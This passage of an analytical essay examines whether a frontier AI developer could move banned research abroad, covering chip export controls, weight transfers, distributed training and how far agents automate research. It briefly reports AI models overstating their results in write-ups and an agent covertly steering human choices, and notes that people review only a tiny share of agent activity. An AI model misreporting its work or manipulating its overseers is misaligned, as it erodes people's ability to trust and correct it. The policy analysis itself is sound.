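*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if regulations "bite". OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so this was mainly a threat to stop serving the European market. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) later listed American companies' signing of the EU's code of practice for AI among the achievements that Congress should build on.

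In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state laws were creating "regulatory arbitrage". The term usually describes a firm moving its activities to wherever the rules are lightest, but Lehane (2025), who wrote the submission's covering letter, used it to warn that China would benefit rather than that American companies would relocate. Lehane argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that the cost of compliance would hold the American companies back. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from the 781 AI bills that it said state legislators had already introduced that year, in return for voluntary cooperation.

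By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules, and Lehane wanted them to cover only the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. The warning about driving innovation overseas comes in a passage about openly published models, most of which Lehane says do not compete at the frontier. Lehane is therefore arguing there for sparing smaller developers, not predicting that OpenAI would move if Congress restricted frontier research.

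Favaro and Clark also think slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave society time to adapt, but that it could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify.

Companies have an interest in making regulation look costly. Redwood Research says they have already used the possibility of relocation as leverage to prevent regulation. Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, because clear rules reduce uncertainty while unclear liability can stop a company from acting. Much of the research behind this view concerns environmental regulation, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness.

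This is a good reply to complaints about testing requirements or audits, which a company can satisfy and carry on working. It is a weaker reply to complaints about a ban, because a developer can't comply with a ban on self-improving models and also keep improving them, however clear the rule is. Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, as evidence that sacrificing safety gives no lasting lead. The same figure suggests that foreign developers could take up restricted work quickly, whether or not an American laboratory moved.

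Companies' policy requests may be better evidence of their plans than their warnings are. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI predicts that AI-accelerated research will increase competition between developers and between nations, and it asks the government to strengthen export controls on chips and close the known loopholes. Tighter controls would make it harder for anyone, including an American company, to build a large computing cluster abroad, so a company that seriously planned to leave would have little reason to request them.

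### Weights without chips

The developer in California could send its whole laboratory to another country as files in under two weeks, but the weights would be useless there without chips to run them.

Supporters of this view reply that the developer can rent chips that are already abroad, as Chinese companies have done with servers in Malaysia. One reader who responded to Redwood Research pointed out that frontier companies don't necessarily run their own data centres, so a company could move to Europe and keep using American ones. The company wouldn't have to move any hardware, but the American government could still order the cloud provider to cut it off. To escape a ban at home, the developer would need chips whose owner could safely defy the American government.

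The number of chips the developer would need depends on what it wanted to do. The chip assumed in the earlier estimate of training costs has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on 13 of them. In practice the developer would rent two servers with eight chips each, for about $90 an hour at $5.60 per chip-hour. Those servers could run a first group of agents to write code, read old results and plan experiments.

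Training a successor with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take those 16 chips about 670 years, on the same assumptions about speed. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 43,000 chips, not counting any for the experiments that come first. A small company can rent 16 chips without attracting attention, but 43,000 would have to come from a provider with a cluster as large as those frontier developers use, and both the provider and its government would know who the customer was.

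## The view that chips and governments hold AI research in place

Even if a foreign provider agreed to rent the Californian developer 43,000 chips, the American government could try to stop the deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the government would succeed. Redwood's essay is about a frontier company so unhappy with American politics or regulation that it wants to escape the US government's control altogether, which would be a more drastic step than sending one banned project abroad.

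Moving is much harder for a company that wants to be independent of the US government. A company that registered in Paris but kept renting chips from Amazon or Microsoft would still depend on firms that have to obey Washington. It would need to move its chips, money and intellectual property as well as its employees.

### How the government could stop a company from leaving

AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what needs a licence to leave the United States. The president can tighten the regulations without asking Congress. A company that ships chips to its own building abroad is exporting them, even without a sale. The government has already used these regulations to restrict exports to the Chinese company Huawei.

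The president could block the money and intellectual property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It allows the president to freeze assets and stop transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The essay's author expects that the loss of American control over frontier AI would qualify. The act could also stop a company that already had enough chips overseas, because the company would almost certainly have to do business with someone there, such as a landlord or a bank. Violating either set of rules can lead to prison. A court had recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but the author thinks the ruling has little bearing on this because tariffs are taxes and a ban on transactions is not.

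A secret departure would probably fail. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand. At 3,000 a batch, one million chips would take more than 330 shipments, and the author thinks a frontier company would have to move several million. Those chips are concentrated in data centres that officials can watch, and any bank, shipping firm or cloud provider that helped would also be breaking the law. The author also expects that a move of hundreds or thousands of employees would be widely reported. Publicity is less certain if agents do most of the research and only a few dozen people have to move, but the chips would be just as hard to hide.

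The employees could instead leave everything behind and start again with their own money. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. The government could threaten to cut off chipmakers from American equipment and software if they supplied the new company. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would have to refuse the new company as a customer, so even paying salaries would be difficult. The employees probably couldn't catch up using only what they remembered. If they took the model weights illegally, the government might notice that a very capable model had appeared without a large training run.

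Frontier research has also become too expensive for most groups of private individuals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's securities filing that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. To pay for that compute, such a company needs money from future customers and investors, many of whom are American.

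Redwood Research also has to show that the government would use these powers. The author compares a frontier company leaving the United States to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan described American dominance in AI as a "national security imperative", and a rule issued under President Biden would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. The author doesn't expect a move to an ally to fare better, since the United States has pressured allies before, for example by using sanctions to make the European Union comply with its Iran policy.

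No frontier company has tried to leave, so this is a prediction about politics. It is less certain when a company wants to leave because of a ban on one kind of research. Congress would pass the ban, but the president would decide whether to block the move. A president who had signed the ban reluctantly might not try hard to stop a company from doing the work in Britain, though one who believed the research was dangerous would have a further reason to stop it.

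A ban would also affect Redwood Research's claim about competitive position, which compares the departing company with American rivals that carry on at full speed. If the ban stopped all those rivals, the departing company would compete only with foreign developers, and a small laboratory abroad might do more of the forbidden research than any laboratory in California.

### Objections about chips

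Moving a company to Europe while still using American data centres would not solve the Californian developer's problem, because the banned research would still take place on American soil.

Another reader asked how the argument fits with a president who allows chip sales to China, and with the American chips going into new data centres in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than the essay assumes, but thought selling chips abroad was different from letting a company move abroad. When Nvidia sells a chip abroad, its profits and jobs stay in the United States, and officials can argue that foreign customers then rely on American suppliers. Officials can also stop the sales later, but it is difficult to make a company return once it has moved.

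The reader also objected that the location of today's chips matters little over two years or more, because companies will by then be using chips that nobody has installed yet. This is a good point about a growing industry. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and none wore out, three quarters of the chips in use after two years would be new. A company that planned its departure early could have its new chips delivered abroad and never move the old ones.

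The essay answers that the government can also control the supply of new chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips and factories in Taiwan make them, but the United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026 kept this claim worldwide for advanced chips. The rule also restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a developer that moved its headquarters abroad could lose its easiest way of getting chips into those countries.

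Other readers doubted that a frontier company would have anywhere to go. One cited figures showing that American venture capital investment reached $340 billion in 2025, about 60% of the world total, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Another thought that any country rich enough to host the company was either China, part of the European Union or so dependent on the United States that it couldn't protect the company. The author was less sure and suggested that many countries, possibly including Saudi Arabia, could be reasonable options if the company found financing.

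The current distribution of chips supports this view. In a dataset of large AI computing clusters that the research group Epoch AI helped to compile, the United States had about 75% of the total computing power in early 2025, China had about 15%, and all other countries combined had about 10%. The dataset was far from complete, and countries in the Persian Gulf have since started large projects. Redwood Research says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, but it couldn't find good estimates of where each frontier company's computing power is.

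A company that can't find enough chips to rent has to build a data centre. Work on a large campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and the first part was running by September 2025, about 15 months later. Elon Musk's xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it used an empty factory and brought in its own gas turbines. A developer that started building only after Congress passed a ban would probably lose at least a year, during which the government could see what it was doing.

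### Whether the government can stop the export of model weights

Redwood Research says moving intellectual property abroad would be illegal. A reader replied that export restrictions apply to some intellectual property but did not seem to apply to model weights.

No export classification currently covers model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and certain models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would abandon the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the official text of the November rule, states that the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinds it. Morrison Foerster points out that the rescission removed the classification for weights.

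However, the government had already shown that it could restrict a particular model without one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

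The dispute was about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, not relocation. Anthropic thought the method revealed only minor problems. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change and said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

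The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to limit exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But no previous order had been this broad, and no export controls had previously applied to access to these models.

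If the department can stop foreigners from using a model that stays on American servers, it would probably also try to stop a company from sending the model's weights abroad. But it would have to act before the transfer, and the Californian developer could copy its weights to a foreign office within minutes, months before Congress voted. A later order wouldn't delete the copy, though it could forbid further transfers and threaten to prosecute employees who used the copy.

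A company could also challenge an order in court. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and he thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. The emergency powers act has an exception for "informational materials", which federal judges cited in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. Nobody knows whether the exception covers model weights. Anthropic obeyed the June order while trying to have it reversed.

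The government therefore has less control over weights than over chips. It can ban exports of both, but a company can copy weights abroad before anyone notices, while a large shipment of chips is hard to hide.

### Why AI-run research may depend more on chips

AI research uses chips to run experiments. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether the method works, and many methods that help small models do little for large ones. When people do the research, salaries and the shortage of good researchers limit how many ideas a laboratory can test. If agents make research labour cheap, the laboratory will soon have more ideas than it has the chips to test.

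Agents can partly compensate by planning better experiments. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ). If σ is high, a laboratory that loses half its chips can make up for much of the loss with more or better thinking. If σ is close to zero, extra thinking is nearly useless without more chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for frontier AI research using two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is about zero. The paper presents this work as a first empirical estimate and notes that its measures of research compute and wages rely on limited data. Which result is right seems to depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data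 do not settle that question.

Agents also need chips to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the experimental compute that tests ideas from the inference compute that runs the agents, and treats a shortage of experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only inference compute, and its author acknowledges that the results don't show when a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent runaway progress.

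A human-staffed laboratory that loses chips runs fewer experiments but keeps all its researchers, whereas an AI-run laboratory loses researchers as well. One estimate, published on an online forum, is that a fivefold cut in compute would slow progress in algorithms by a factor of about two with human researchers and about 3.5 with full automation.

For human researchers, the estimate assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to:

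(speed of research labour)<sup>0.5</sup> × (compute)<sup>0.5</sup>

This form is a Cobb-Douglas function, which implies that σ equals one, a value between the two in the 2025 paper. If compute falls by a factor of five and the number of researchers stays the same, progress slows by a factor of 5<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.2.

In a fully automated laboratory, the same cut also leaves only a fifth as many agents. They are as fast and as capable as before, but fewer of them work in parallel. Adding parallel workers is less useful than making each worker faster, because they duplicate effort and wait for one another, so the estimate takes another square root and treats a fifth of the agents as equivalent to labour that is 5<sup>0.5</sup> times slower. The total slowdown is:

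5<sup>0.5 × 0.5</sup> × 5<sup>0.5</sup> = 5<sup>0.75</sup> ≈ 3.3

The author raised this to 3.5, expecting that experiments would matter more under full automation and that a chip shortage would also slow some individual agents. Exponents from a survey for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, give nearly the same results, 2.0 and 3.3. The slowdown would be smaller if research depended mainly on data from outside the laboratory, but the author doubted this would make much difference.

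The exponents are informed guesses, and the author intended them for changes close to present conditions. A relocating developer could face a much larger cut in compute. If it had a million chips in the United States and could rent only 43,000 abroad, its compute would fall by a factor of 23. The same formulas then give a slowdown of 4.8 times with human researchers and 10.5 times with full automation.

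The comparison would change if σ were very different from one. If compute and labour were strict complements and chips were already the limit, both laboratories would slow by the full factor of 23. If they were strong substitutes, the human-staffed laboratory would lose relatively little, but the AI-run laboratory would still lose most of its agents. Unless chips are the only limit, automation makes a laboratory's people easier to replace abroad and the loss of its chips more damaging.

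### Training models across many small sites

The developer might try to avoid needing a large data centre by dividing a training run among many small ones. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the thousands of chips in an advanced training run had to be in one place, but newer methods have made this less true. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine what the copies have learned. The sites exchange far less data than the chips in an ordinary training run do, so they can use a normal internet connection.

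In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how far a well-funded developer could take this. Each simulated site had at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, above which one proposed international agreement would require registration. The developer had up to two years. The table shows the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each of three sizes of training run. The last column gives the size of a well-planned run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

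| Size of run (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

(The smallest arrangement slightly exceeds its target.)

The method works well for modest runs. Two sites are enough for 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and 34 can reach the level at which the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations. Costs rise steeply beyond that. The largest run in the table, which roughly equals the estimated training compute of GPT-4, costs more than 100 times as much as the middle one but is equivalent to only about three times as much well-organised training.

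Costs rise partly because copies that train separately diverge, and combining them loses some of what they learned. A small site also has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman thinks this adjustment overstates the inefficiency of training a model slightly longer than the ideal, which many developers do on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run. But the smaller model in the largest run would receive 51 times the ideal amount of training.

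These figures for large runs are uncertain. The largest published run using this family of methods trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to as many as 250 times that number. Still, the conclusion that distributed training can exceed existing and proposed legal thresholds seems fairly safe, because the lower thresholds are close to the size of runs developers have already done.

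The two-year limit is generous to a developer that moves abroad alone. A long training run can be a waste of time when technology is improving, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates, hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, software efficiency by 3 and spending by 3.5. The terms sum to about 2.67, which gives a limit of roughly four and a half months. Rahman gets two years by assuming that an international agreement has slowed all three. If only the United States restricted research, foreign rivals would keep improving and the developer's limit would be closer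 to four and a half months. According to Rahman, six months would still be enough to pass the legal thresholds by a wide margin, but with less total computing.

Thousands of small sites are also hard to keep secret, even though each one is inconspicuous. People have to install and maintain the equipment at every site, and any of them could report it. Rahman thinks authorities in a market economy would easily notice a private company buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, and recommends a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. These measures would work less well if a foreign government were protecting the operation.

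Larger sites would avoid much of the inefficiency. Rahman cites an Epoch AI study, which concluded that 23 large data centres could train a model together over 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. A developer could therefore combine several medium-sized data centres in friendly countries if no single one was large enough, but it would still need to find the chips. Rahman's largest run uses about 75,000 H100s for up to two years, compared with 43,000 similar chips for 90 days in a single cluster. Distributed training therefore reduces the need for one huge building, but the developer has to obtain more chips from suppliers the American government can pressure.

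## How many people AI-run research still needs

Scientists who are reluctant to move can keep AI-run research in a country only if the work still needs many of them, or a few whom nobody else can replace. If a laboratory had to bring hundreds of scientists with it, their reluctance could stop the move before the laboratory looked for computing power elsewhere. The three views therefore differ first on how many people a laboratory can leave behind.

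### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday measures running time. For *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI added up the hours that coding agents ran in its research organisation and converted them into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the equivalent as 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts by itself. That is about one agent running day and night for each researcher. By November the ratio had reached 5.7, or nearly two agents running day and night for each researcher, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

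An agent that repeats a failed test all night adds as much to this ratio as one that discovers a better training method. OpenAI also defines researchers broadly, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use.

Spending has risen even faster than running time. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

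Anthropic counts agents instead of hours, and in August 2026 it had about 30,000 doing research and engineering at any one time. If they all worked around the clock, they would put in the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day. But Anthropic has reported that sessions with Claude, its model, spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If that is true of these agents, only about 6,000 are working at a given moment.

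The company's third figure, which is more relevant to a relocating laboratory, is Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning that it does large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic found no part of the work in which Claude operates fully autonomously.

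The 26% is a share of tasks weighted by how long they take people, so a week spent tidying data counts as much as a week spent on the idea that makes the next model better. Some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude.

These shares allow a rough estimate of staffing needs. If the work Claude leads took no human time, and Claude halved the time people spend on the 64% where it collaborates, a laboratory of 2,000 people could do the same work with 840. The first assumption is too generous, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, and the second is a guess. For the laboratory to manage with 50 people, AI would have to take over 97.5% of the human working time.

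However, the Californian developer only needs to move the project that the ban covers. If that project took up a tenth of the laboratory, it would need 84 people under the same assumptions. Some projects may also be much more automated than the average. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide share can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task, and they want companies to report such lines separately. A developer could move one of these lines with very few people, even if the rest of its laboratory still needed hundreds.

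### How much faster the research goes

Employees believe agents have raised their output, but they disagree about how much. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and notes that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

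OpenAI instead asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. Someone who is just willing to make that trade thinks six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about two thirds per person. A fourfold gain would justify giving up 75% of the team. The surveys covered different companies and months, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even hypothetically, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the higher estimate.

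METR, an independent evaluator, came closer to measuring progress itself. It studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, a non-profit that summarised the assessment, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

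Anthropic had tens of thousands of agents but worked only about twice as fast as before. Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it. Experiments also take time and chips to run, however quickly an agent writes them.

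Researchers disagree widely about how much progress speeds up when workers become more productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that progress would double if each worker became about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which the author interprets as about 40 times and considers far too high. The same uncertainty applies to losing workers, so nobody can say with confidence how much a developer would slow down if it took its agents abroad and left most of its people behind.

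### Agents on a problem with a score

The best published case for a laboratory with hardly any people is Anthropic's $18,000 project, released in April 2026. The agents studied weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a less capable model can reliably train a more capable one. Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

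The measure of success was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovers 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% would score 79.4%.

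Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. Anthropic wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

The agents had 800 hours, compared with about 80 for two people working a 40-hour week. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher, and the two people might have got much further in ten weeks. This objection matters less for relocation, because a developer can run another 720 agent-hours in any country where it has chips, but it can't get another nine weeks of work from a scientist who has refused to move there.

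A more serious limit is that the problem had a known floor and ceiling, so the agents could always tell whether an idea had helped. Even with that feedback, the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's larger models.

### Where agents fall short

Many research problems have no reliable score, and some that have one are still too hard for agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

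*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, an agent that can do all the engineering but reach a conclusion that experts reject is risky to leave unsupervised in a foreign data centre, particularly if its report overstates the result.

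Companies also record how often agents need help with ordinary work. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks at the company that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In newer figures, published on November 18, the share of such tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. For tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain some of the improvement.

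An intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of fixing problems. If most are short, a single researcher abroad could look after many agents. Idle time in Claude sessions is only weak evidence that researchers already have too little time to keep up with their agents, because an idle session costs little and researchers may open more sessions than they need. If there is a shortage, a laboratory that left half its researchers behind would keep its agents waiting longer.

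Agents' abilities are also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A relocating developer could bring its existing inference code, but it would need engineers to rewrite the code if the chips abroad were of a different kind. Those engineers seem to be among the people agents are least able to replace.

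### Which people would have to move

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision that people still make. Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model.

Authorisation takes few people. At the companies Pistillo and colleagues describe, it is the job of chief executives, chief scientists, and safety officers and committees. If the chief executive wants to move the project, the developer may already have most of the approval it needs.

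Setting the direction of research takes little time, but it is harder to move. Anthropic describes it as a single-digit percentage of the work. A laboratory is easy to move only if a few people make most of the important choices. Suppose direction-setting takes up 5% of the work in a laboratory of 2,000 people, the equivalent of 100 full-time jobs. If 100 people did all of it, a rich company might be able to persuade them to emigrate. But if every employee spends 5% of the week deciding what to try next in a narrow speciality, moving 100 people takes only a twentieth of that judgement abroad.

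It is less clear whether agents could make those choices instead. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Several models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model available in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

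Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming every decision resembles one group or the other, Mythos Preview would do better than people overall only if people chose badly more than about two thirds of the time. It could probably replace a researcher who often chooses badly, but a developer would lose a lot by using it to replace one who seldom does.

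The people AI-run research still needs may be scarcer than those whose work agents take over. Many engineers can write the code for an experiment that somebody else has designed, and agents now write most of it. Few researchers have a record of choosing experiments that improve frontier models, and most of those who do already work for a frontier developer. They can demand very high pay to emigrate, or refuse whatever the offer.

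This scarcity may not last. When OpenAI's staff sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Others in the same interviews still criticised agents' research judgement. Globaia, summarising the METR assessment, similarly reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers see "signs of life".

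People may also contribute less than it seems to the decisions they formally make. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. If managers mostly approve what agents suggest, a laboratory could lose some of its managers without its decisions changing much.

### Colleagues and know-how

Agents also weaken some of researchers' reasons to stay where they are. Stem cell scientists told Levine that collaborators and good facilities mattered most to them in a move. Much of what colleagues do for one another in an AI laboratory is practical help, which agents are taking over. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests also fell in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign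 that they had moved to another channel run by people.

An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret. Work used to depend on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, and each favour "created a little debt, a little mutual awareness". A researcher who gets this help from Claude could get it just as easily in another country, and would leave fewer working relationships behind by moving. Colleagues who argue about ideas over lunch are harder to replace, and scientists may have had them in mind when they answered Levine.

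People also carry less of the know-how in their heads. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If the engineers who stay behind have never read most of the code, a laboratory loses less by moving without them, because agents abroad can read the same files. But the people who move will understand less of what they have brought. When agents get stuck on a fault, a small foreign office may have nobody who can find it, and it can't call former colleagues if they would risk prosecution by helping.

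The number of people a laboratory needs also depends on how closely it chooses to supervise its agents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. A company can do this amount of review with a very small staff.

Regulators could increase the number of qualified people a laboratory needs. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The laboratory would therefore need somebody who understands each important contribution. A host country that wanted to attract the laboratory could choose not to adopt this rule, so the same research might need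 fewer people abroad than at home.

### Whether companies employ fewer people

If agents were already replacing researchers, the change should appear first at the frontier developers. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their number of researchers as a sign of automation. They describe this as relatively straightforward and think outsiders could estimate the number from public sources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute, but it leaves out headcount. OpenAI's September report gives agent use per researcher without the number of researchers.

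Total headcount at the companies has grown. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand two years later. Many of the newcomers work in sales, support and other jobs outside research, so the number of researchers per project could have fallen even as the total rose. Still, the growth makes it unlikely that the company had found a way to do without people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026) that automation might not reduce staff. If AI does 90% of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person becomes about ten times as productive. But a month later he argued that AI might inherently cause lasting job losses. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market as a whole by the summer of 2026, when unemployment was 4.2%.

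A growing company may be keeping people it could manage without. Anthropic reports that its staff now generate far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so an additional researcher is still useful. A developer racing its rivals will hire anyone who helps it go faster, but after a ban it might have to choose between continuing abroad with a tenth of its researchers and stopping altogether. The number of people it employs in California is therefore only an upper limit on the number it would have to move.

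Small developers are a better guide to the minimum. The paper that introduced DeepSeek's R1 model lists about 200 authors, and R1 came close to the best American models of the time on many tests of reasoning. DeepSeek achieved this before agents did much of anyone's research, so a laboratory could already be small enough for a determined government or investor to relocate, if its members were willing to go. But DeepSeek built on methods that larger companies had published, and a laboratory that wanted to lead the field would probably have needed more people.

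The minimum number of people could fall quickly. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect agents to be able to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. These are companies' forecasts about their own products. If the forecasts are roughly right and Congress passed a ban in 2026, the laboratories it covered would at first still depend on scarce researchers, but within two years they might need only a few executives and some technicians to keep the machines running.

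## What happened when computing work was restricted in one place

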